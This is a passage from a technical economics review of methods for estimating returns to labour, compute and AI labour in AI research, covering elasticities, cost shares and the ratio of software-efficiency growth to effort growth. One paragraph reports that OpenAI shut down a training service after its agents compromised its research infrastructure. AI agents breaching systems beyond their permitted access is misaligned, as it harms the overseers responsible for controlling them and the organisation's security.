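Leaving out an input can also distort estimates of how much harder ideas are getting to find. If equipment is scarce but only researchers are counted, the resulting lag in output will look like ideas getting harder to find. Growiec and colleagues argue that this happened in Bloom and colleagues' work, and that the United States has instead lacked the research capital needed to find new ideas.

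In a power function, adding capital changes the measured trend in research productivity only if capital and labour grew at different rates. In Growiec and colleagues' data, research capital grew by 3.4 per cent a year and research labour by 2.1 per cent.

Capital grew faster than the number of researchers, so adding it as an input makes the fall in research productivity steeper. Growiec and colleagues' closest measure to a growth rate of ideas is new patent applications divided by patents in force, which rose by about 0.8 per cent a year. Relative to the number of researchers, that ratio fell by 1.3 per cent a year. With a capital exponent of one third, the combined input of labour and capital grew by about 2.5 per cent a year, and the ratio fell by about 1.7 per cent a year relative to that input.

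Their more optimistic conclusion comes from two other choices. They measure output by the number of patent applications, which grew by 3.2 per cent a year, and they treat capital as a complement to labour, with productivity that varies over time. In their preferred estimates, effective research capital lagged behind effective research labour, and overall research productivity fluctuated around a constant level.

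The result changes when Growiec and colleagues measure output by the growth of total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues did. The elasticity of substitution is still below 1, at about 0.6, but the productivity of research labour now falls by 2.5 per cent a year and that of research capital by about 3.5 per cent. These declines result partly from the method. To avoid taking the logarithm of a negative growth rate, they use one plus the growth rate. This quantity barely changes from year to year, so the productivity of the inputs has to fall roughly as fast as the inputs grow.

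Growiec and colleagues say that this version tests whether *exponential* growth is getting harder to achieve, rather than growth of any kind. β measures the same thing, since the left side of the research production function is a proportional growth rate. Their evidence on complementarity is therefore a reason to include research capital in R, but it does not remove the case for a positive β.

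## Attempts to separate labour from compute with other data

To estimate the labour exponent a and the compute exponent b separately, economists need cases in which researchers and compute did not grow together. They can find some by comparing projects from the same year, which can start from the same state of knowledge but use very different amounts of compute.

### Differences between projects

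Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, compared published AI models on two standard tests of computer vision. In image classification, a model names what a picture contains, and in object detection it also locates the objects. For each paper, they estimated the compute used to train the model and the quality of the research team, then measured how far the model improved on the baselines that papers of the time used for comparison.

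They measured improvement in odds. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4, and one that is right 84 per cent of the time has odds of 5.25. The gain, g, is the log of the ratio of the two, here about 0.27. The regression is

log g = year effect + a log S + b log C + noise

where S is a score for the team's human capital and C is training compute. The year effect absorbs whatever papers from the same year have in common, including how hard progress had become by then. The estimates of a and b therefore come mainly from comparing papers with their contemporaries.

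| Task | Papers | Time trend added | Compute exponent, b (standard error) | Human capital exponent, a (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | No | 0.111 (0.021) | 0.246 (0.086) |
| Image classification | 96 | Yes | 0.140 (0.029) | 0.350 (0.085) |
| Object detection | 40 | No | 0.246 (0.106) | 0.352 (0.165) |
| Object detection | 40 | Yes | 0.253 (0.090) | 0.319 (0.158) |
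| Both | 136 | No | 0.145 (0.022) | 0.278 (0.088) |
| Both | 136 | Yes | 0.176 (0.017) | 0.298 (0.076) |

These estimates are much more precise than a handful of yearly figures for a lab could give. They are also fairly stable, as b stays between 0.10 and 0.16 when the image classification papers are grouped into periods of 6 or 18 months instead of 12. However, adding a time trend for image classification raises b by about a quarter and a by about 40 per cent, so those two estimates still depend on how the model handles time. The trend makes little difference for object detection.

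The bigger problem is that some of Besiroglu and colleagues' b, possibly most of it, is the return to training a bigger model, whereas the compute exponent in the research production function should be the return to running more experiments. Their C is the compute for the final training run, and their outcome is accuracy. A longer training run usually makes a model more accurate even without new ideas, and they chose their measure of improvement partly because it fits this known relationship.

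To measure labour, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict citations and journal rank from the authors' track records, and made it compress each team into a single score. The score predicts these outcomes much better than simple counts of publications or citations do, but they acknowledge that it has no natural unit. If they had used the square of the score instead, the regression would have fitted equally well and a would have been half as large. So neither a nor the ratio of b to a carries over to a count of researchers, and neither does their conclusion that a lab should spend 29 to 44 per cent of its research budget on compute.

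They also checked whether the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, as a power function requires, by adding the squared difference between log S and log C to the regression. Their estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1. These estimates support a power function less strongly than the tight clustering suggests, because the method is an approximation that works best when σ is near 1, and because the squared term depends on the scale of the human capital score.

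Other errors could push b either way. Papers that report their compute may be the ones that used a lot of it well, which would make b too high. Trial runs are missing from C, and if their share of total compute varies from paper to paper, the added noise makes b too low.

### From a paper to a whole field

Even perfect estimates for individual papers would not give the exponents for a field. In the image classification estimates without a trend, a and b add up to about 0.36, so a team that doubles both its inputs raises its expected gain by about 28 per cent. If the whole field instead doubles its researchers and compute by running twice as many projects of the same size, the regression predicts the same gain for each paper as before. The field might progress twice as fast if the new projects all find different things, or no faster if they repeat the old ones. Its λ could be anything from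 0 to 1, and comparisons between papers can't narrow that range.

Spillovers bias the estimate in the opposite direction. When one team publishes a good method, other teams use it, and the benefit shows up in their later papers or in the year effects rather than in the first team's gain. The year effects also absorb rising difficulty, so this kind of study can't estimate β or the total return.

### Differences in relative prices

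When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher, and how much more depends on σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used this relationship to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu focus on σ because it changes the condition under which automated research accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is 1, which gives a power function, a must be greater than β. If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, so that each advance makes the next one easier. Progress would then also accelerate with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

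A lab gets a given amount of effort most cheaply when the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount. With w and p again as the costs of a researcher and a unit of compute, and s as the weight on compute in the effort function, this means

(s/(1 − s)) (E/L)^(−1/σ) = p/w

Solving for E/L and taking logs gives

log(E/L) = σ log(s/(1 − s)) + σ log(w/p)

The slope of a regression of log compute per researcher on the log price ratio is therefore σ. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rises 100-fold when σ is 2 and about threefold when σ is 0.5. This method doesn't need data on software progress.

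Their second version changes what counts as compute. As AI models grow, the experiments needed to improve them may have to grow too. So they replace E with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models:

N = xE/T

Here T is the compute used to train those models. The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs, and would be 1,000 if experiments a thousandth of the size were just as informative. An experiment now costs pT/x, and the same steps as before lead to

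log(E/L) = constant + σ log(w/p) + (1 − σ) log T

Adding a control for training compute, with no other change to the regression, lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 (standard error 0.34) to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The first estimate implies that compute and researchers are easy substitutes. The second is negative, which the model does not allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

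### Why the two answers conflict

Suppose that over some period wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rises 30-fold, and the largest models grow 1,000-fold. A lab's spending on compute relative to staff has then tripled. If the input is taken to be raw compute, the lab has shifted its spending towards the input that became cheaper, as it would if the inputs were substitutes, and the figures imply a σ of about 1.5. If the input is taken to be full-size experiments, each one now costs 100 times as much relative to a researcher, and the lab can run only 3 per cent as many per researcher. The lab has then shifted its spending towards the input that became more expensive, as a firm does when it can't easily do without an input, and σ is about 0.76.

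Both calculations use the same history and differ only in the assumption about how much research a unit of compute can support as models grow. More generally, spending data can't determine σ when the productivity of one input may be changing relative to the other.

Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute as a control should not change the estimate, so a change would favour the second version. But their data can't support this test, because they had no separate series for research compute. They applied the same ratio of research to training compute to every lab and year, based on a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

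As a result, E is always T/3, and log T appears on both sides of the second regression. It cancels out, leaving a regression of headcount on the price ratio and training compute. If every lab had kept its headcount constant, the estimate of σ would be exactly zero whatever its true value. The near-zero result therefore means only that headcount had little relation to relative prices once training compute is held fixed. The fit of 98 per cent does not support the estimate either, because the outcome contains one of the explanatory variables. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong", because their method amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

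The assumed ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. This estimate and the assumed ratio may define research differently, but a method that needs the ratio to stay constant for a decade is poorly supported if the ratio is uncertain even for one lab in one year.

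Whitfill and Wu tried several variations:

| Version | Observations | σ, raw compute (standard error) | σ, frontier experiments (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

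They describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is fair for the second version, but recalculating compute prices lowers the raw-compute estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

The last row deals with the possibility that wages and compute use both respond to something else, such as researchers becoming more productive. It uses only the part of the price ratio that local wages for skilled workers predict. This assumes that local wages affect a lab's mix of inputs only through what the lab has to pay. Common trends remain a problem because local wages may also have risen while labs were scaling up for other reasons. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that growth in training compute explains much of the variation in their data.

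The standard errors are probably too small as well. Whitfill and Wu had to guess some wages from job postings, and their headcounts include staff who do no research. When they allow for errors in the data, the standard errors of the main estimates rise to 0.66 and 0.42. The data also cover only four firms, too few for the usual corrections to work well.

Readers who discussed the paper online also objected that the training data cover only published models and imply that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 together cost around $30 million, when it spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024 alone. An undercount by a constant factor would not change the slope, but one that varied with relative prices would. Another objection was that labs may not be free to choose the cheapest mix of labour and compute, because they can't hire as fast as they would like and they get discounts for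 buying chips in bulk.

A third objection was that better software makes experiments cheaper, so the true price of compute for research has fallen faster than the price of chips. If wages rise 1.4-fold a year relative to chip prices and compute per researcher rises 2.4-fold, σ is about 2.6. If software efficiency also doubles every year and experiments benefit in full, the price ratio rises 2.8-fold and effective compute per researcher 4.8-fold, which lowers the estimate to about 1.5. Cheaper experiments would also weaken the argument that compute holds back automated research, because the same chips could run more experiments as software improved. But the gain disappears if labs use better software to train more capable models and each experiment has to grow to match.

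Finally, the method treats all researchers as alike. It covers what happens when a lab hires more people, but AI systems doing research might get more out of each experiment if they were much faster or more able than people. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Randomised budgets

An experiment could vary the inputs directly. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, proposed giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each researcher improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggested randomising both staff and compute across teams. Random assignment would remove the bias that arises when successful teams attract more resources.

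Such a trial could also help separate λ from β. Software efficiency hardly changes in a few weeks, so the trial would measure immediate returns. If it found a λ of 0.5, and past data gave a total return of 1.25, β would have to be 0.4.

The main obstacle to a randomised trial is the number of teams it would need. Suppose b is 0.2, so that doubling a team's compute raises its output by 15 per cent, and the output of otherwise similar teams typically differs from the average by a factor of 2.7. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect would need about 800 teams with the normal budget and 800 with double that budget. If the larger budget were 16 times the smaller, about 50 teams on each would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues describe randomised trials of staff and compute as expensive, and on these assumptions few labs could run one with ordinary teams.

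A cheaper option they propose is to use AI labour instead of people. The lab could set AI agents the same research problem many times over, which would remove much of the variation between teams. It could also vary the amount of labour far more widely than it could with people, and estimating σ requires this. The table below takes λ as 0.5 and assumes equal spending on staff and compute at the start:

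| σ | Progress if only staff doubles | Progress if both double | Progress if only labour rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% faster | 41% faster | 1.4 times as fast |
| 1 | 19% faster | 41% faster | 3.2 times as fast |
| 2 | 21% faster | 41% faster | 5.5 times as fast |

Doubling the staff barely distinguishes between these values, but a hundredfold increase does so clearly. However, the trial would measure the returns to current AI labour, which still relies on people. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

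Any trial would also miss some effects of scale. One team with extra compute doesn't duplicate much of other teams' work, but if a lab doubled every team's budget, the teams might duplicate a lot of each other's work. Results from small models may also not hold for large ones, and Ho and Whitfill point out that only a few organisations could afford to check.

They also propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs perform in large ones. The results would help settle the conflict between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. If small experiments of a fixed size kept identifying the best methods as models grew, raw compute would be the right input. If the smallest useful experiment grew in proportion to the largest models, the right input would be the number of frontier experiments. The right input could easily be something between the two.

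### Asking managers

The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is a survey asking research managers by what factor their progress would increase if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both. For small changes, the first two answers give a and b, and the third gives λ. If σ is 1, the third answer should equal the product of the first two. If the third answer is higher than that product, the inputs are complements.

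With the numbers in the table above, managers would have to distinguish a 15 per cent improvement from one of 19 or 21 per cent. Few people could do this reliably, so a survey might give a rough ratio of a to b but would provide little information about σ. Managers may also exaggerate the value of whichever input they are trying to get more of.

Related surveys give some idea of how reliable the answers are. Anthropic's engineers estimate their productivity gain from AI at about 4 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who think this is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside frontier labs as future work.

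On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The amount of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, fell sharply. In principle, a sudden fall in compute with much the same staff would let a researcher estimate b. But teams were also busy rebuilding their workflows, and many of the remaining runs with the newest models were tests of safety measures.

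A further restriction in August applied only to the most capable models. OpenAI reports that the compute allocated to them fell by 59 per cent within a week, but about 85 per cent of the freed compute went to other models. Total compute for this work hardly changed, so the August restriction is even less useful for estimating b.

### A hundredfold rise in AI labour

The biggest break in the common trend comes from AI labour. In the July 2026 statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. At the growth rates typical of recent years, staff would have grown about 1.6-fold in that time and the chip stock about 1.8-fold.

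Other figures from the company support this. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median research user of its coding agent produced 56 times as much output with it in June 2026 as in November 2025. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation, up from less than one before June.

A share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1 per cent or less, so the effect on total effort could still be small. If K enters the effort index with an exponent of 0.01, a hundredfold rise in K increases effort by about 5 per cent, compared with 58 per cent if the exponent is 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out of their main calculation because AI labour was probably still a small part of research spending and their estimate of software progress dates from 2024.

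In principle, an observer could estimate the exponent on K by checking whether progress sped up. Suppose software efficiency normally triples in a year, λ is 0.5, and effort was 58 per cent higher for the whole six months. Software efficiency would then double over that period instead of rising 1.7-fold. Published estimates of yearly software progress differ from one another by much more than this, and most are averages over several years.

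Better data would not be enough, because the exponent has probably changed. With a power function, a lab that minimises its costs spends a constant share of its budget on each input, however much prices change. A hundredfold rise in AI labour's share of OpenAI's research compute is hard to reconcile with constant shares. One explanation is that AI labour became much cheaper for a given quality and is a good substitute for other inputs. Another is that agents became able to do tasks they couldn't do before, which changes the production function. Both would lead OpenAI to use far more AI labour, but they imply different effects from the next hundredfold increase.

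OpenAI's spending data suggest that the quality of coding agents and the amount researchers used them rose together. The median researcher's daily use was worth about $150 in June, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and more than $600 by mid-August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that most of this rise began in late July, and guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the extra usage was a result of progress in AI. A regression that treated it as an independent cause of progress would have the same bias as one based on labs that buy more chips after a breakthrough.

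## How a ratio of growth rates gives the total return

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the total return, r, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This calculation requires much less data than estimating the labour and compute exponents separately, which takes data that hardly anyone has.

### The derivation

With g_A and g_R again as the growth rates of software efficiency and effort, the research production function in logarithms is

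log g_A = log θ − β log A + λ log R

The rate at which the log of a quantity changes is the growth rate of that quantity. Differentiating with respect to time therefore turns log A into g_A and log R into g_R, and the constant log θ drops out:

d(log g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

The left side is the rate at which progress itself speeds up or slows down. Growth in effort raises it and rising difficulty lowers it. On a balanced growth path g_A is constant, so the left side is zero and the two terms on the right are equal. Dividing both by β g_R gives

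r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

The calculation needs neither λ nor β. The pace of progress stays constant on a balanced path, so we can measure directly from the record how much the extra effort has increased software efficiency.

The growth rates have to be logarithmic. If software efficiency triples every year, g_A is the natural log of 3, about 1.10. If effort grows 2.5-fold a year, g_R is about 0.92, and r is 1.20. Dividing the percentage increases, 200 by 150, would wrongly give 1.33. Counting doublings gives the same r as logarithms, since tripling is 1.58 doublings and a 2.5-fold rise is 1.32 doublings.

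Only growth rates enter the formula, so an analyst who counts half of a lab's researchers every year still gets the right answer. A fixed delay between research and its results doesn't change the answer either, because on a balanced path research effort grows at the same rate every year.

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it for rough calculations. Davidson used it in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a further reason to prefer the ratio to the separate exponents. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency depends on an underlying level of AI technology that has no natural unit. Rescaling that level changes β but not the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth. Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Of the inputs to the ratio, published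 estimates disagree most on g_A.

### The growth rate of effort

Nobody observes R, so g_R has to come from the growth of the separate inputs. If one per cent more staff raises effort by ε_L per cent, and one per cent more experimental compute raises it by ε_E per cent, then

g_R = ε_L g_L + ε_E g_E

With the power function R^λ = L^a E^b, these two elasticities are a/λ and b/λ, which add up to 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this involves no loss of generality, because R is only an index and they can define it so that doubling every input doubles R. The exponent λ then absorbs any duplication of work.

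The elasticities are still unknown, but we can infer them from a lab's budget. Suppose a lab spends $300 million a year on research, $100 million on staff and $200 million on compute. If it spent $3 million more to buy one per cent more of everything, effort would rise by one per cent. If the lab also minimises its costs, the last dollar it spends on each input must add the same amount of effort, so an extra $3 million buys about one per cent more effort however the lab spends it. One per cent more staff costs $1 million, so it must raise effort by a third of a per cent. The elasticity of effort with respect to staff therefore equals staff's share of the budget.

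The general proof takes the same steps. If w is again the cost of a researcher and p that of a unit of compute, a lab that minimises wL + pE for a given amount of effort chooses L and E so that

w = μ ∂R/∂L and p = μ ∂R/∂E

where μ is the cost of one more unit of effort. Multiplying the left equation by L and the right one by E gives the spending on each input. Since doubling both inputs doubles R, a theorem of Euler's says that L ∂R/∂L + E ∂R/∂E equals R, so total spending is μR. Labour's cost share, S_L, is then

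S_L = wL/(μR) = (∂R/∂L)(L/R) = ε_L

The same holds for compute, and for K, the compute that runs AI researchers. The growth rate of effort is therefore an average of the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by cost share:

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

This result holds for any elasticity of substitution, σ, as long as the shares are current. If σ is not 1 and the inputs grow at different rates, the shares change over time. With σ below 1, spending shifts towards the slower-growing input, and the growth rate of effort falls towards that input's growth rate. A balanced growth path therefore strictly requires either a σ of 1 or inputs that grow at the same rate. If the growth rates are similar, the shares change little over a few years, and an average of the starting and final shares is accurate enough.

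### Labs that do not minimise costs

The argument assumes that labs know what each input is worth and can buy as much of it as they want. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this may not hold, but argue that cost shares are still informative because they show what the lab believed about the value of each input. A lab that overrates compute will buy too much of it, so the compute share will be higher than the true elasticity.

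Shortages also make spending shares differ from the elasticities. Suppose a lab can't hire as fast as it wants, and an extra dollar spent on researchers would add twice as much effort as an extra dollar spent on compute. To recover the elasticities, we have to count each dollar of staff spending twice, so a labour share of one third corresponds to an elasticity of one half. A shortage of chips would have the opposite effect.

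Even the shares are hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of one-third for salaries, but this is a share of the cost of training models, which may differ from the share of a whole research budget. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say that estimating the total return requires data on how companies divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report these figures.

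### How much the shares matter

Suppose that software efficiency grows threefold a year, staff 2.5-fold and compute 3.3-fold, and that labour accounts for a third of the cost. Then

g_R = (1/3)(0.92) + (2/3)(1.19) = 1.10

and r = 1.10/1.10, or about 1.0. If the share of one third is wrong, the result hardly changes. A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of its parts, so r must lie between 0.92, where only compute counts, and 1.20, where only staff counts. Someone who knows nothing at all about the shares can still give those bounds.

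They would be much wider if staff had doubled each year while compute quadrupled:

| Labour's share of cost | r if staff grows 2.5-fold and compute 3.3-fold | r if staff grows twofold and compute fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| One third | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One half | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Two thirds | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.58 |

The highest possible r is the lowest multiplied by the ratio of the two input growth rates, which is 1.3 in the middle column and 2 in the right-hand column. The division between labour and compute therefore matters little only when the two have grown at similar rates. The hiring shortage described above, which raises the labour elasticity from a third to a half, moves r from 1.00 to 1.04 in the middle column and from 0.95 to 1.06 in the right-hand column.

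The common trend in staff and compute, which makes a and b hard to separate, is therefore an advantage here. In their own calibration, Cunningham and colleagues round the growth of staff, compute and software efficiency all to threefold a year, so the shares drop out altogether and r is 1.

AI labour could change this result. If K grows 100-fold in six months, its growth rate is about 9.2 a year, more than seven times that of either other input. If it accounts for 1 per cent of the cost in the example above, r falls from 1.00 to 0.93, and at 5 per cent r is 0.73. If the cost shares are unknown, the lower bound on r drops to 0.12, which is too low to be useful. These figures also keep software progress at threefold a year, a 2024 estimate, although progress and effort should be measured over the same period.

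### Using total spending instead

Cunningham and colleagues give a second way to measure g_R, which starts from the total research budget. Spending on an input is its price times its quantity, so the growth of total spending splits into two parts:

g_spend = (share-weighted growth of input prices) + g_R

The growth of effort equals the growth of spending minus the growth of prices. This is useful because a company's accounts are more likely to include total spending than the number of researchers or experiments. The method also accounts for differences in talent, to the extent that pay reflects them.

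Suppose that, for the same lab with a labour share of one third, wages rise by 20 per cent a year and the price of compute falls by 30 per cent. The lab's staff costs triple each year, its compute costs grow 2.3-fold, and its total spending grows about 2.5-fold. Input prices, weighted by cost share, fall by about 16 per cent a year. Dividing the growth in spending by the change in input prices (2.5 / 0.84) gives threefold growth in effort and an r of 1.0, as before.

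The choice of price index matters more here than the labour share did:

| Treatment of prices | Yearly growth of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Index of wages and compute prices | 3.0-fold | 1.00 |
| No adjustment | 2.5-fold | 1.19 |
| Wages only | 2.1-fold | 1.48 |

Bloom and colleagues divided spending by wages, which is reasonable where research consists mostly of people's time. In a lab that spends two thirds of its budget on compute, dividing by wages would miss most of the growth in effort. Cunningham and colleagues say that no existing price index suits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly and wages don't. A suitable index would need the cost shares as weights, so this method also requires the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues also found no series of total research spending over time.

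Erdil and colleagues add that spending may be an inaccurate measure of effort even when adjusted for wages. When a field already employs many of the people who are good at it, the next person it hires may be less productive than average. Measured effort would then grow faster than true effort, and the ratio would be too low.

### When progress is speeding up or slowing down

If g_A is changing, the two terms in the differentiated equation no longer cancel. Keeping the left side and dividing by β g_R gives

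r = g_A/g_R + (d log g_A/dt)/(β g_R)

The last term corrects for being off the balanced path. It is positive when progress is speeding up, so the simple ratio is too low, and negative when progress is slowing down. But the correction depends on β, which steady data can't identify.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, lets β range from 0.1 to 1, with a default of 0.32. The table below uses that range. It assumes that g_A and g_R are both 1.1, which makes the simple ratio 1, and that g_A rises or falls by 10 per cent a year.

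| Rising difficulty, β | Size of the correction | r if g_A is rising | r if g_A is falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 0.09 |

The correction is tolerable for a rough estimate when β is 0.5, but it is nearly as large as the estimate itself when β is 0.1. A forecaster also cannot simply take β from a model like this one. According to *GATE*, modellers often derive β from an estimate of the total return, so using it to correct that estimate would be circular.

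A change of this size would also be hard to detect. If g_A rises by 10 per cent, yearly software progress goes from threefold to about 3.35-fold, a difference much smaller than the disagreement between published estimates. Cunningham and colleagues defend the assumption of steady growth by arguing that past algorithmic progress has been smooth. They don't expect the assumption to hold if AI begins to speed up its own development, and they list measurement off the balanced growth path as future work.

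Assuming that λ is at most 1, as Tadepalli and many other modellers do, gives a bound on r even when β is unknown. In the example above, r must be at least 1.10 if progress is speeding up and at most 0.92 if it is slowing down. This gives the direction and minimum size of the error, but not its maximum size, because a sufficiently small λ is compatible with an r far from the simple ratio.

### How quickly a field returns to the balanced path

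If effort keeps growing at a constant rate, progress moves back towards the balanced path. When software efficiency has been growing faster than it would on that path, difficulty builds up faster than the growth in effort can offset, so efficiency growth slows. When efficiency has been growing more slowly, its growth speeds up. Close to the path, the gap shrinks at the rate λ g_R.

With g_R at 1.1 and λ at 0.5, half of any gap closes in about 15 months. With λ at 0.1, that takes more than six years. Gaps still close faster in AI than in the US economy, where research input grew by about 5 per cent a year. At that rate, closing half of a gap would take 13 years if λ were 1 and 54 years if it were 0.25.

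The ratio is therefore unreliable just after a sudden change in the growth of effort. Suppose that the true r is 1 and that g_R jumps from 1.1 to 2.2, perhaps because AI agents have taken over part of the research. At first software efficiency grows no faster than before, so the ratio drops to 0.5. A year later it has recovered to 0.75 if λ is 0.5, but only to 0.55 if λ is 0.1. Anyone who calculated the ratio during that year would wrongly conclude that the total return had fallen sharply.

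### Small immediate returns

Erdil and colleagues worked out how the ratio behaves without assuming balanced growth. They used the integrated form of the equation, in which the rise in A^β is proportional to the total of R^λ over the period, and compared software efficiency at three dates. If effort rises continuously, the true r approaches the simple ratio as λ becomes large.

If λ is large, R^λ grows so quickly that the most recent effort dominates the accumulated total, and the growth of current effort is a good guide to how fast the total grows. If λ is small, a year with ten times the effort adds little more than any other year, so software efficiency rises mainly because time passes. In the extreme case of a team that never grows, g_R is zero and the simple ratio is infinite, even though the team keeps making progress, though more and more slowly, and its true r may be modest.

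When λ is known from another source, Erdil and colleagues suggest using accumulated effort instead of current effort. Suppose the team of constant size has worked for ten years and its software efficiency quadrupled in the last five. Its accumulated effort doubled over those five years, so one doubling of accumulated effort produced two doublings of efficiency. If efficiency was already far above its starting level by the end of year five, β is about 0.5 and r is about 2λ. The result still depends on the assumed λ, but it is no longer absurd.

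The ratio can be far too high, as the chess engine Stockfish illustrates. Its software efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the ratio is 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to the same data and estimated r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. If the fitted value is right, the ratio is about three times too high and wrongly puts r above 1.

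Their fitted exponents explain the gap. With λ at 0.392 and β at 0.476, effort growing by 23 per cent a year raises the growth rate by about 9 per cent a year, while rising difficulty lowers it by 26 per cent. On these figures Stockfish's growth rate was falling by about 17 per cent a year, so the engine was far from a balanced path. The correction is −1.57, which brings 2.4 down to 0.82. A large part of the improvement also came in a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. The simple ratio treats that jump as ordinary growth, whereas the fitted model allows for rare jumps.

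Erdil and colleagues found the largest gap between the ratio and the fitted value for Stockfish. For US productivity, the two differ by only about 10 per cent. In four other areas of software, the ratio was between 1 and 40 per cent higher than the median from a fuller statistical analysis. That agreement is partly a result of the analysis's starting assumptions, which they chose so that steady growth in effort and efficiency would be the typical outcome.

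### Ideas from outside

The ratio also credits the measured effort with all of the progress. A lab's researchers read papers from universities and other companies, and they use programming tools that somebody else wrote. If these make each unit of the lab's effort more productive, θ is no longer constant. Let it grow at the rate g_θ. On a path with steady progress, the condition becomes

g_A/g_R = r + g_θ/(β g_R)

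so the ratio overstates r. If outside ideas raise θ by 10 per cent a year and g_R is 1.1, it is too high by 0.18 when β is 0.5 and by 0.91 when β is 0.1. These are the same amounts as in the correction for accelerating progress, and once again they depend on β.

Outside progress may instead arrive as finished improvements that the lab adopts. Suppose that g_A is 1.1, that 0.3 of this comes from elsewhere, and that the borrowed improvements make the lab's own research no harder. The lab's effort then accounts for only 0.8, so with g_R at 1.1 its true r is 0.73, while the ratio gives 1. The bias is smaller if the lab would otherwise have found the borrowed improvements itself, because they then use up some of its easy gains and slow its own research. If they make further research harder by as much as the lab's own discoveries do, and arrive at a constant rate slower than the lab's research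 could sustain alone, the ratio eventually settles at the true r.

Counting outside researchers as part of R would remove much of the problem, but it isn't obvious which ones to include. Erdil and colleagues give the example of computer chess, where effort could mean the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing. Suppose staff at the leading labs grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of researchers in the wider field grows 1.5-fold, and software efficiency grows threefold. Then r is 1.2 on the narrow count and 2.7 on the broad one.

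If the lab's effort and outside effort grow at the same rate, the ratio is the same whichever is used to calculate it, but it measures the return to everyone's effort together. For example, if the lab's own effort has an exponent of 0.3, outside effort has an exponent of 0.2, and β is 0.5, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.2)/0.5 = 1. If only the lab automates its research and the rest of the field carries on as before, the total return to the lab's extra effort is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

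## Estimates of the total return from sparse data

A ratio of growth rates gives an estimate of the total return, r, but no range of error. To judge how far the true value might lie from the estimate, a researcher needs a model of how irregular progress is. Erdil and colleagues built such models by adding random noise to the research production function, and applied them to a chess engine with hundreds of observations and to four fields of software with one observation each.

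### Adding noise to the equation

One of their versions is

dA/A = θ A^(−β) R^λ dt + η A^(−β/2) R^(λ/2) dW

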